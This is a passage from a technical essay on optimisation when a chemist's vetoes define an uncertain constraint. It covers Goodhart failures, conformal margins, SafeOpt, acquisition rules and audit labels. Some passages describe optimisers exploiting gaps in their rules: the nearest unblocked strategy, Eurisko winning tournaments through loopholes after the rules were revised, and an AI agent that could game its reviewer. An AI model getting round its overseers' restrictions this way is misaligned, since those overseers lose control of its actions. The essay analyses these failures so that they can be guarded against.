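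In decision analysis the error is in the estimated value, whereas in the running example the score is exact and the error is in the limit. This error also inflates the expected score, because a limit that is too high lets the optimiser choose a temperature that is not really allowed. Under the learned constraint, the laboratory expects a score of 1.15, but the best it can get is 1.0.

More data does not remove the optimiser's curse. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a planner who picks the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample. They point out that as the sample grows, the chance of underestimating that decision's true cost by any fixed amount can shrink to zero, but the chance of underestimating it at all does not. Likewise, more verdicts bring a learned limit closer to the true one, but proposals at the learned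 limit can fall on the wrong side of the true limit just as often. Whether frequent but tiny violations matter depends on the kind of harm.

The usual remedy is Bayesian. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later. Such an analysis pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly where the evidence is weakest. If its assumptions are right, it removes the bias from picking the highest estimate. For a constraint, however, this only brings the violation rate back to one half. If the learner sets each solvent's limit at the median of its updated beliefs, the true limit is equally likely to lie above or below the learned one, whichever solvent the optimiser picks. To get below one half, the learner has to add a margin of extra distance from the learned boundary.

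### Types of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures that Goodhart's law describes into four types, according to how optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy.

The solvent example illustrates regressional failure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

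Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In one version, called model insufficiency, the learned relationship is roughly right where the data came from but wrong further away. This happens in the running example, where "u at most 0.65" is nearly right at v = 0.4, where all four verdicts came from, but the optimiser applies it at v = 1. In the other version, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was built for.

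Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose careful students write both safe recipes and long safety notes, and the learned constraint uses long notes to predict approval. An optimiser that can edit the notes will get a dangerous recipe accepted by lengthening them. Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. A plain search over temperatures and concentrations involves no such agent, but a trained AI agent that can predict its reviewer's reactions might be one.

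*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. It also suggests that extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply. The running example fits this. A cautious learner might lower its temperature limit from 0.65 to 0.6, the highest temperature the chemist has approved. But the verdicts contain no information about concentration, so the optimiser would still propose v = 1, and u + v would be 1.6.

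How bad over-optimisation gets depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. If a learned limit has 1,000 normally distributed errors, the largest is typically just under 5 times the size of the median error. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the largest is typically about 460 times the median.

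These papers mostly discuss systems that maximise the proxy itself. In the veto loop, the optimiser maximises the score, and the proxy only has to pass a threshold. Maximising the predicted chance of approval would move proposals well inside the accepted region, but an optimiser that only has to pass the threshold does not favour safe acceptances over marginal ones.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

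After a veto, the next proposal is often a slight variation on the one the chemist just refused. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia entry on AI safety, describes the general problem. If a system's best option is X and its designers add a penalty that they think excludes everything like X, the next-best option may be whatever is most similar to X without triggering the penalty.

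*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for this to keep happening. The search must favour neighbours of X for the same reason it favours X. The space must be too rich for anyone to describe all those neighbours. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people value. A chemistry laboratory is likely to meet all three conditions, but noughts and crosses fails the second, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose.

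How long the problem lasts depends on how widely the learner generalises from each veto. At one extreme, a learner starting the running example from scratch might refuse only mixtures less than 0.1 away from a vetoed one. The optimiser first proposes u = 1 and v = 1, which scores 1.5. After a veto it proposes u = 1 and v = 0.9, which scores 1.45, and after another veto it has two options that score 1.4. All four mixtures are far over the chemist's limit.

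Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on the number of vetoes this learner could need. In two dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 is a disc with an area of 0.0314, so covering the forbidden half of the square, which has an area of 0.5, takes at least 16 vetoes. In six dimensions, the ball has a volume of π³(0.1)⁶/6, or about 0.0000052, and covering a forbidden half of the unit cube takes at least about 97,000 vetoes. A chemist who judged one proposal a minute would need about 200 eight-hour days to make that many. The actual numbers would be higher because the balls overlap and stick out of the region.

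The vetoes need to cover only the forbidden candidates that outscore the best allowed one, because those are the only forbidden candidates the optimiser uses. In the running example these are the mixtures that score above 1.0, which make up a quarter of the square, so the minimum falls from 16 vetoes to 8. If only one in a hundred of the forbidden candidates in the six-dimensional cube outscored the best allowed one, the minimum would still be about 970. The minimum doesn't fall at all if the score rises in exactly the direction that the chemist's rule forbids, because every forbidden candidate then outscores every allowed one.

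Most learners generalise further than this. One that fits a straight boundary can rule out half the square after a few vetoes, though it may then refuse good mixtures. Arbital's entry recommends that the system stay within categories people have actively approved, instead of avoiding those they have forbidden. A learner could do this by accepting only mixtures within 0.1 of an approved one. Unexplored regions would then be off limits by default, but progress would be slow. The best allowed mixture in the running example lies 0.57 from the nearest approved one, so the chemist would have to approve at least five more mixtures before the learned constraint accepted it.

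### Eurisko

The early AI program Eurisko is an example of a search that got round one set of restrictions after another. *Nature of Heuristics III* describes how Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent a trillion credits on spaceships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko changed its designs, discarded illegal ones and simulated battles between the rest.

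Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, just under the limit of 100, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. One of the program's own rules of thumb was that the right choice is almost always nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko also exploited thresholds in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny boat that ordinary ships could not hit. If the fleet was losing, this boat could hold the line while the other ships withdrew for repairs. The battle would then in effect start again.

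Eurisko won, and the organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's unusual features, for instance by banning repairs. The new rules opened different loopholes, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet that was mostly fast and had no armour. The organisers planned further changes for 1983.

Unlike the veto loop, Eurisko had the complete written rules and could check whether a fleet was legal. Its designs exploited the gap between the rules and what their authors intended. The organisers also intervened once a year, not after every proposal. Lenat reviewed the program's results each morning, removed ideas that looked wrong, and took 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. The account covers two tournaments and comes from the program's author. Still, the organisers had seen what the program exploited and had a year to respond, and their revised rules could still be exploited.

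### Measuring errors where the optimiser goes

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, by Raghav Thind and colleagues, tests whether a standard safety margin from conformal prediction protects the candidates that an optimiser returns. To set the margin, the laboratory takes random candidates that it did not use to fit the model and measures how far the true constraint value exceeds the model's prediction for each. It then chooses a margin larger than about 90 per cent of these errors. For a new random candidate, the prediction plus the margin reaches or exceeds the true value at least 90 per cent of the time, a property called coverage. But the laboratory needs a low selected risk, the probability that a returned proposal violates the true constraint.

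Theorem 1 of the paper proves that coverage does not constrain selected risk. For any coverage level and any number p from 0 to 1, there is a problem in which the coverage is as promised and the selected risk is exactly p.

The proof uses a unit square and the same true constraint as the running example, u + v at most 1. The model ignores u and predicts u + v − 1 as v − 1, so its error is u. Over random points, this error is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A coverage of 90 per cent therefore needs a margin of about 0.9, which leaves only mixtures with v up to 0.1. Every objective rewards a higher v, so the optimiser always ends on the line v = 0.1. Some objectives also reward a low u and lead to the point (0, 0.1), which is allowed. The rest reward a high u and lead to (1, 0.1), where the sum is 1.1. The selected risk is the share of objectives that reward a high u, which can be anything from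 0 to 1. Raising the coverage to 99 per cent moves the line to v = 0.01, but the sum is still above 1 where u = 1.

The model in this construction is too lenient everywhere, but Thind and colleagues show that the result also holds for a model whose errors average zero. The result carries over to the running example if the model ignores concentration instead of temperature. A 90 per cent margin then allows only temperatures up to 0.1, and the optimiser returns u = 0.1 and v = 1. The margin cuts the score from 1.15 to 0.6, but u + v is still 1.1.

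Giving more weight to random candidates that resemble the returned ones cannot repair the margin when some of the returned candidates lie on the learned boundary (Proposition 2). Such weighting needs absolute continuity, which fails in the square because the boundary is a line and random candidates have zero probability of landing on it. The proposition extends this to other shapes, provided that the model's errors have a continuous distribution and that the laboratory fixes any further correction without using the calibration data. In one part of the study, 64 per cent of the returned candidates lay on the boundary in one simulated problem and 70 per cent in another.

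The experiments used three simulated engineering problems: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant called Williams–Otto that must produce enough product, and the Hanoi water network, which must keep up the pressure at every junction. The margin covered 89 to 94 per cent of random inputs but hardly changed the returned decisions:

| Problem | Violations without the margin | Violations with the margin |
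|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, violations were slightly more frequent with the margin than without it. The violation rates are close to one half, the rate symmetric errors would give, but this may be a coincidence. The researchers had fitted these models to err on the safe side at most training points, which should lower the rate. But two of the five kinds of objective they describe are designed to steer the search towards points where the model was too lenient, which should raise it.

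In a separate diagnostic on the reactor and the plant, Thind and colleagues tested whether the margin fails everywhere near the boundary or only where the optimiser goes. They compared random inputs, returned decisions, and random inputs as close to the boundary as the returned decisions. The margin covered 89.5 to 99 per cent of the random inputs in all 30 runs. At the returned decisions, coverage fell below 90 per cent in 26 runs, and in the worst it was 17 per cent. A returned decision on the boundary that the margin doesn't cover is a violation. In almost every run where the comparison was possible, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher at the random inputs near the boundary than at the returned decisions. The loss of coverage therefore came mainly from the objective, which steered the optimiser to the parts of the boundary where the model was too lenient.

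The researchers also added a penalty to the objective that pulled the search towards a fixed point well inside the constraint. Coverage at the returned decisions rose as they increased the penalty, reaching 100 per cent in 28 of the 30 runs. A very strong penalty makes every objective return nearly the same point, so the final figure is unsurprising. The rise at weaker penalties is better evidence that the push towards the boundary causes the loss of coverage.

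Thind and colleagues fitted each model to numerical simulator readings at sampled inputs, not to vetoes of the optimiser's own proposals, and then used it for many different objectives. A veto loop keeps the same objective and gets a verdict on every proposal, so it corrects some of the model's errors as it runs, though from fewer and less detailed labels. Their results apply most directly to a laboratory that fits a constraint once and then changes its objective.

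### When boundary-hugging is harmless

The best proposal can be on the boundary. The best allowed mixture in the running example lies on the true boundary, as do the best designs in several real engineering benchmarks, and a laboratory that stayed away from the boundary would get a lower score with no benefit in return. If the limit is exact, such as a budget or the volume of a container, the optimiser should use all of it.

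Proposing points near the boundary is also harmless when a violation has minor consequences. If the chemist catches every forbidden proposal, a violation takes a minute of the chemist's time and produces a useful label. If the optimiser in the running example kept v at 0.4 and always proposed the midpoint between the highest approved temperature and the lowest vetoed one, ten more verdicts would narrow the gap between them from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

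The same behaviour is dangerous when the limit is uncertain and a violation does damage before anyone can object. It can also be dangerous when the limit is exact but the risk rises gradually, so that a run just inside the limit is almost as risky as one just outside. Suppose the chance of a runaway reaction is 1 in 1,000 at a limit of 100 degrees and falls tenfold with every 10 degrees below it. Runs spread evenly between 60 and 100 degrees have an average risk of about 1 in 9,000. If an optimiser places every run at 100 degrees, the risk per run is nine times as high. The chemist would approve each run, but if they set the limit expecting scattered runs, they did not agree to the higher total risk.

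Missed vetoes are another danger. Suppose the chemist approves every allowed proposal and catches 95 per cent of the forbidden ones. If 5 per cent of proposals are forbidden, about 1 in 380 approved proposals is forbidden. If half are forbidden, as with a single limit and symmetric error, the figure rises to about 1 in 21. If 96.9 per cent are forbidden, as with five equally attractive directions, 61 per cent of approved proposals are forbidden, even though the chemist is just as careful. The real figure could be higher, because proposals just over the limit are the hardest to tell from allowed ones. The learner also records each missed veto as an approval, which can move the learned boundary further out.

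## Choosing the next proposal while the constraint is still uncertain

How the optimiser handles uncertain candidates partly determines how many forbidden proposals reach the chemist. A learned constraint usually gives each candidate x an estimated probability of approval, P(x). If P(x) is 0.4 and the score is excellent, some optimisers will propose x and others will exclude it. This choice also affects which candidates get labels, and therefore which of the model's errors go uncorrected.

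Many of the rules below use expected improvement, a common acquisition function. If f* is the highest score among the approved candidates so far, then

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]

Expected improvement, EI(x), is the average amount by which x would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. In the running example, the score is a known formula and the best approved mixture scores 0.8, so EI(x) is the amount by which u + 0.5v exceeds 0.8.

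### Scoring a veto as a bad result

The simplest method handles vetoes without learning a constraint. When the chemist vetoes x, the optimiser records the worst score seen so far, min(y₁, …, yₙ), as if x had been run and received that score. It then refits its ordinary surrogate, which predicts low scores around x, so the search moves elsewhere.

Giving every violation the worst possible score creates a sudden drop at the chemist's limit, because a mixture just inside it may have the best score of all. Most surrogates assume that scores change smoothly, so the penalty also lowers their predictions for good mixtures on the allowed side. Gelbart and colleagues tried this method when tuning a program that finds topics in documents. It did much worse than a separate constraint model, and they attribute this to the surrogate's difficulty with sharp jumps. They averaged only five runs per method.

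This rule keeps proposals away from every past veto. The errors that persist are false rejections near the true boundary, where the best mixture in the running example lies. Without P(x), the laboratory also can't tell whether the optimiser avoids a region because of low scores or vetoes.

### Weights and thresholds

With a separate model of approval, the optimiser can multiply the two quantities, as Gelbart and colleagues do:

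a(x) = EI(x) · P(x)

A vetoed candidate brings no improvement, so if the score and the verdict are independent, the product of EI(x) and P(x) is the improvement the laboratory can expect after allowing for a veto. When no candidate is likely enough to be acceptable under the model, Gelbart and colleagues drop EI(x) and choose the candidate with the highest P(x) until they find an acceptable one.

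The product is still the usual choice. Diaz-Aylwin, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints*, used it to tune the magnets of a fusion reactor without disturbing the edge of the plasma. They found that ranking candidates well isn't enough when the feasible region is very thin, because nearly all the candidates are infeasible. So they measured how the plasma edge responds to small changes in each magnet, worked out the approximate shape of the feasible region, and drew candidates from inside it. This method depends on measurements that a chemist who only says yes or no can't supply.

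Weighting does not exclude any candidate whose P(x) is above zero, so a high-scoring false rejection still has some chance of being labelled. Candidates in low-scoring regions have almost no chance of being labelled.

A stricter rule has the optimiser maximise its acquisition function, α(x), only among candidates with P(x) above a minimum probability t. This creates a hard edge in the proposal distribution. A wrongly rejected candidate whose estimate falls below t can return to the search only if a nearby approval raises that estimate. With t at 0.8, the record also fills up with approvals, which rule out some locations for the limit but do little to pinpoint it.

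The threshold can also vary from place to place. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, require only

P(x) ≥ 0.5 − σ(x)

where σ(x) is the classifier's uncertainty at x. Where the classifier is unsure, the optimiser may propose candidates that will more likely than not fail.

A fourth formula interpolates between the acquisition function and the probability:

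a(x) = (1 − cˢ) · α(x) + cˢ · P(x)

Here c is the share of trials that have failed, and s is a setting that the user chooses. As c rises, P(x) counts for more. The formula implies that a larger s is riskier, because c is a fraction and raising it to a higher power shrinks the weight on P(x). *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the formula, describes a larger s as safer, yet it sets s to 1,000 to switch the classifier off. In most of its tests it also caps P(x) at 0.5, so that the optimiser gains nothing by favouring candidates that are almost certain to pass.

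Two mixtures from the running example show how much the choice matters. The hot, dilute one (u = 1, v = 0) scores 1.0, so its expected improvement is 0.2. The cooler, concentrated one (u = 0.55, v = 0.7) scores 0.9, so its expected improvement is 0.1. Suppose σ(x) is 0.1 for both, and the classifier gives the hot mixture a 0.45 chance of approval, because it is far from anything the chemist has judged, and the concentrated one a 0.7 chance, because all the approvals so far were at similar temperatures. Two of the four verdicts were vetoes, so c is 0.5.

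| Rule | Hot mixture | Concentrated mixture | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | hot |
| Threshold of 0.5 | excluded | 0.1 | concentrated |
| Threshold of 0.8 | excluded | excluded | neither |
| Threshold of 0.5 − σ(x) | 0.2 | 0.1 | hot |
| Interpolation, s = 1 | 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325 | 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.4 | concentrated |
| Interpolation with the cap | 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325 | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 | hot |

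The hot mixture is the best one the chemist would allow, and the concentrated one is forbidden because its u + v is 1.25. The fixed threshold of 0.5 leads to the veto, even though it looks more cautious than weighting. A threshold protects only against risks the classifier has already learned, and this classifier has learned nothing about concentration. The probabilities are invented, and if the hot mixture's had been 0.3, weighting would also have picked the concentrated one.

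### The Anubis benchmarks

Hickman and colleagues compared eleven strategies, including random search, on problems from chemistry and materials science. Their classifier is a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The update on yes-or-no data must be approximated, as in the hidden-function model of Gelbart and colleagues. That model uses sampling, but Hickman and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact answer.

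A failure in these benchmarks uses up a run, but a veto doesn't, so the comparison carries over better for the number of failures than for search speed.

They first used artificial test functions with regions marked as infeasible. On the four continuous functions, they ran each strategy 100 times, with 100 trials per run, and ranked the strategies in every run from 1 (best) to 11. Weighting and a threshold of 0.5 both had an average rank of about 4.4 over the four functions, and a threshold of 0.8 averaged 4.5. On these functions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 halved the average share of infeasible trials, from 20 to 10 per cent, and barely worsened the rank.

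Scoring failures as bad results was the most cautious method on three of the four functions, with 3 to 9 per cent of trials infeasible, but its average rank was 6.6. Ignoring the failures made 63 to 94 per cent of trials infeasible, because nothing stopped the optimiser from suggesting the same failed settings again. An optimiser that didn't learn from a chemist's vetoes would likewise keep proposing experiments the chemist had already rejected.

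Two further benchmarks used data from real research. One was a search through 1,276 possible perovskites, which are crystals used in solar cells. Only 111 of them passed a set of computed stability tests, and 7 had the desired electrical properties. The other was a search for the most potent of 270 possible kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drug. About 21 per cent of the 270 could not be made. The table gives the percentage of all candidates that each strategy tried before it succeeded, and the percentage of those trials that failed.

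| Strategy | Perovskites tried | Failed | Inhibitors tried | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.6 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Ignore failures | 8.9 | 86.9 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Score failures as bad results | 4.2 | 80.4 | 11.9 | 25.4 |
| Weighting | 5.0 | 85.4 | 8.0 | 27.6 |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 5.7 | 83.9 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 4.1 | 74.8 | 10.9 | 27.8 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 16.2 | 19.9 |
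| Interpolation, s = 2 | 3.9 | 78.3 | 10.3 | 27.7 |

The naive methods did surprisingly well. On the perovskites, scoring failures as bad results required testing 4.2 per cent of the candidates, compared with 3.9 per cent for the best strategy. That gap is about four materials and within the margin of error. On the inhibitors, ignoring failures was the fastest method. It didn't get stuck there because the software never repeats a candidate from a finite list and most of the molecules could be made. A threshold of 0.8 reduced the failures but took about twice as many trials.

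Hickman and colleagues' averages imply that the threshold of 0.5 avoided about 60 failed perovskite experiments, not the roughly 180 they report. Ignoring failures took about 114 trials, 99 of which failed, while using the threshold took about 52 trials, 39 of which failed. For the inhibitor benchmark, chemists had tried to make only 96 of the 270 molecules, and a model trained on those 96 predicted the outcomes for the rest, so its "true" constraint is partly learned from a selective record.

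If failures hardly matter, they advise using whichever rule is likely to be fastest. They recommend a threshold of 0.5 or interpolation with s = 1 if failures are moderately inconvenient, and a threshold near 0.8 if failures are very inconvenient. Knowing roughly what share of candidates is forbidden also helps, but a laboratory starting to collect vetoes usually doesn't know this.

### Searching along the boundary

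Tian and colleagues observe that the best design is often right next to designs that fail. For example, an engineer who wants a light aeroplane wing removes material until the wing is about to break. They examined nine engineering benchmarks, including a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a set of planetary gears. When the best design was unknown, they approximated it with millions of trial evaluations. In all nine, the best design was exactly at the limit of at least one constraint.

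The BE-CBO method sets a moving lower threshold of 0.5 − σ(x) on P(x). The classifier is a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. P(x) is the average of their predictions, and σ(x) is the standard deviation. P(x) has no upper limit, so the optimiser isn't forced to the boundary. It moves there because expected improvement is higher near the boundary, and it can cross because the threshold is below 0.5.

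They tested BE-CBO on the nine benchmarks and three artificial functions, with 200 evaluations per run and ten runs per problem. BE-CBO was consistently among the best methods. On the largest problem, a beam with 30 variables, it came slightly behind a method that confines its search to a trust region, a limited neighbourhood of the best design so far. Much of the gain came from the classifier. Performance dropped significantly on half the problems when they replaced its neural networks with a Gaussian process.

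BE-CBO's proposals fall on both sides of the learned boundary, so its record contains the vetoes and approvals that locate the limit most precisely, but only where scores are high. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, found the same pattern with a different selection rule. They used 550 runs to calibrate a six-parameter simulator of American health insurance. Regions that didn't help the optimisation received so few runs that the estimated chance of a violation there mostly reflected the statistical model's starting assumptions, and they left parts of those regions out of their plots.

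Gramacy and Lee also give a reason to cross a limit on purpose. Their rule favours candidates whose results would be most informative about the allowed region. In one example with a forbidden interval from 2 to 4, the rule's first choice was 3.75, which is forbidden but very informative about the scores just above 4. This reasoning requires a score from the forbidden run. In a veto loop the run never happens, so the laboratory gains only one more veto from crossing the limit.

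Tian and colleagues separate physical limits from limits that users impose, and warn that with imposed limits the best design may be in the interior rather than on the boundary. This warning applies to limits set by a chemist.

Whether the best allowed proposal lies at the limit depends on whether the score is still rising where the vetoes begin, not on whether a person set the limit. For example, a chemist may refuse hot, concentrated mixtures because the reaction might run away. Heat raises both the yield and the danger, so the best allowed mixture will be at the limit, even if the chemist stops well short of the real danger. A physical optimum may lie beyond such a cautious limit, in which case the limit itself holds the score down.

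A chemist might also veto experiments for reasons unrelated to what raises the score, such as repeating published work or using a solvent the laboratory is trying to phase out. The best candidate could then be far from any vetoed experiment. If so, BE-CBO would probably lose little. When Tian and colleagues moved the optimum into the interior of their three artificial problems, the method still found it and remained competitive, though all three problems had only two variables.

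More seriously, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the consequences of testing infeasible designs. A test that burns out a motor counts as one evaluation, the same as a test of a sound motor.

### Never leaving a region shown to be safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation instead tries to avoid every violation during the search. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains that ordinary constrained methods require only the final answer to be feasible, whereas safe methods require every trial to be feasible with high probability. It cites an application to tuning an isotope-separation process, where a safe method reduced violations by about 80 per cent.

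The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of its intended uses is medical treatment, where each setting must keep the patient comfortable. SafeOpt needs a few settings that are known to be safe, a numerical measurement g(x) that must stay above some level h, and a limit L on how fast g can change. From the data so far it computes a pessimistic estimate of g:

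ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β · σ(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted value, σ(x) is now the uncertainty about g, and β sets the degree of pessimism. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already known to be safe,

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region, and tries the most uncertain. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the most uncertain settings are usually on the edge of the safe region. So this method hugs a boundary as well, but a deliberately pessimistic one.

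The guarantee depends on β, which in the theory is the sum of a measurement-noise term and B, an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm is larger for functions that are bigger or vary more rapidly. If B is at least the true norm and the other assumptions hold, the pessimistic estimate is valid everywhere with the stated probability.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that hardly anyone computes β this way. Every implementation they knew of used a shortcut, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function with each of three choices:

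| How β was set | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with B a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |
| From the theory, with the true norm | 0 |

Under the theory, at most 1 per cent of runs, or about 100, should have had a violation. These counts come from one artificial function, so the exact rates mean little, but they show that the guarantee fails badly when B is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out B from what an engineer would realistically know about a machine. Choosing a huge B to be safe isn't a solution, because the safe region may then never grow.

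They propose dropping B and relying only on L and on a limit E to the measurement error. If a trial at x gave the reading y, then x′ is safe when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose a vessel has 2 bar of pressure to spare at 100 degrees, the gauge is accurate to 0.2 bar, and the spare pressure falls by at most 0.2 bar per degree. The rule permits (2 − 0.2)/0.2 = 9 more degrees. If the spare pressure really falls by 0.1 bar per degree and the gauge reads exactly, it shows 1.1 bar at 109 degrees, which permits another 4.5 degrees. The steps keep halving, so the temperature approaches 118 degrees, 2 degrees short of the true limit. No step can exceed the limit as long as the assumptions about the gauge's accuracy and the rate of fall both hold. An engineer can often judge these assumptions from physics or simulation, but must do so in advance, because the trials needed to measure L would also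 have to be safe.

Other researchers have tried to keep the original method and estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for a method that deliberately overestimates the norm. But a review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still says that it is not always clear how to set these parameters for a truly unknown function.

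Vetoes fit this framework poorly. The vessel rule works because the gauge measures how much room is left, whereas an approval shows only that the remaining room is not negative. With y at zero, the formula permits no step, even without measurement error. A safe search that learned only from yes-or-no verdicts would therefore need much stronger assumptions to go beyond the mixtures the chemist had already approved.

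It would also leave many false rejections in place. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best setting that a search can reach safely from its starting point, which may be much worse than the best safe setting overall. *BOATS* (2024) notes that if the safe settings form separate islands, the search may miss the ones it didn't start on. Two good solvents with no workable mixture between them, for example, would be two islands. The record would consist almost entirely of approvals from one island, and might show no sign that anything was missed.

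### What a verdict at the edge is worth

BE-CBO and SafeOpt represent a real disagreement. Proposals at the edge teach the optimiser most about the limit, and they also cause the most violations. A simple calculation shows the exchange rate. If the chance of approval is P, the information in one verdict, measured in bits, is

−P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

This is 1 bit when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the answer is almost certain. The table compares three optimisers that each collect 10 bits, assuming that their probabilities are accurate and that the chemist misses 5 per cent of forbidden proposals.

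| Chance of approval | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed | Forbidden proposals | Forbidden proposals approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 21 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 124 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

If the chemist's time is the main limit, the best proposals are those at the edge. If a missed veto could destroy the laboratory, the cautious optimiser is better because it learns the same amount with a quarter of the dangerous approvals, though it needs twelve times as many verdicts. The bits measure only what the laboratory learns about the proposals themselves, so a verdict that also settles many similar candidates is worth more than the table shows.

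Proposing mixtures near the edge is more attractive when a chemist can veto them than when a robot learns by crashing, because a refused mixture harms nobody. How much more depends on how reliably the chemist catches forbidden proposals close to the limit. The laboratory can also change its rule for choosing proposals as circumstances change. *Portfolio-Based Constrained Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Materials Design* (2026) describes a system that switches between four acquisition functions during a campaign, one of which looks only for feasible candidates. A language model acting as "Feasibility Advocate" recommends one of the four to an arbiter. A chemist could make the same decision, proposing near the edge while the runs are small and harmless, and raising the threshold before scaling up.

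## Getting labels the optimiser would not have asked for

An optimiser rarely proposes candidates that score poorly or that its learned constraint firmly rejects, so the chemist rarely judges them. To fill these gaps, the laboratory can show the chemist some candidates it picks by a rule other than the optimiser's objective. The chemist's verdicts on these candidates are called audit labels.

Audit labels are easy to get in a veto loop because the chemist judges a description of the mixture. A laboratory can learn that a mixture is forbidden without mixing anything, whereas a bank has to make a loan to get a label. The laboratory also does not have to run an audited mixture that the chemist approves.

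*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tests this advantage on agents that learn from a user's labels what to seek and what to avoid. The user labelled hypothetical steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The model trained on these labels recognised every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent had visited none of them in training. The competing methods could get labels only for states their agents had visited. Those agents mostly avoided unsafe states in training, so the methods learned little about them, and the agents often crashed when deployed. However, the test measured only the share of unsafe states that the model recognised, so a model that classed every state as unsafe would also have scored 100 per cent.

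### Random audits of the accepted and refused regions

The simplest audit is a random draw from the region that the learned constraint accepts. After four verdicts in the running example, the learned constraint is "u at most 0.65", and the chemist would veto 32.5 per cent of the mixtures it accepts. A single random audit misses this error 67.5 per cent of the time. The chance that ten audits all miss it is

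0.675^10 ≈ 0.02

Ten questions therefore have a 98 per cent chance of revealing that the rule is wrong.

Random audits are much worse at finding errors that cover a small share of the region. If a share e of the region is wrong, m audits all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the error at least once, the laboratory needs 8 audits when e is 32.5 per cent, 29 when it is 10 per cent and 299 when it is 1 per cent. Finding very rare dangers would take far more of the chemist's time.

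False acceptances that score above 1.0 make up only 3.5 per cent of the accepted region, so ten random audits would miss them all about 70 per cent of the time. But the optimiser's next proposal is one of them, so audits of the accepted region are mainly useful for finding low-scoring false acceptances.

To find false rejections, the laboratory has to audit the refused region, and random draws are the only audits that cover all of it. In the example, the chemist would approve 17.5 per cent of that region, so the probability that ten draws find no false rejections is 0.825^10, or about 15 per cent. One approval can be enough to overturn the rule. If the chemist approves u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, no limit on temperature alone fits both this approval and the earlier veto at u = 0.7 and v = 0.4, so the learner has to take concentration into account.

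The laboratory can also restrict the draw to refused mixtures that score above 0.8, the best approved score so far. The chemist would approve about 12 per cent of these, so the laboratory would need eight or nine questions on average to find an allowed mixture that beats the current best. Asking about the highest-scoring refused mixtures would work badly, because those are the mixture u = 1, v = 1 and its neighbours, all forbidden.

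Even a laboratory with few runs left can look for false rejections this way, because an audit takes a minute of the chemist's attention and uses no runs.

### Why fixed thresholds fail where random decisions succeed

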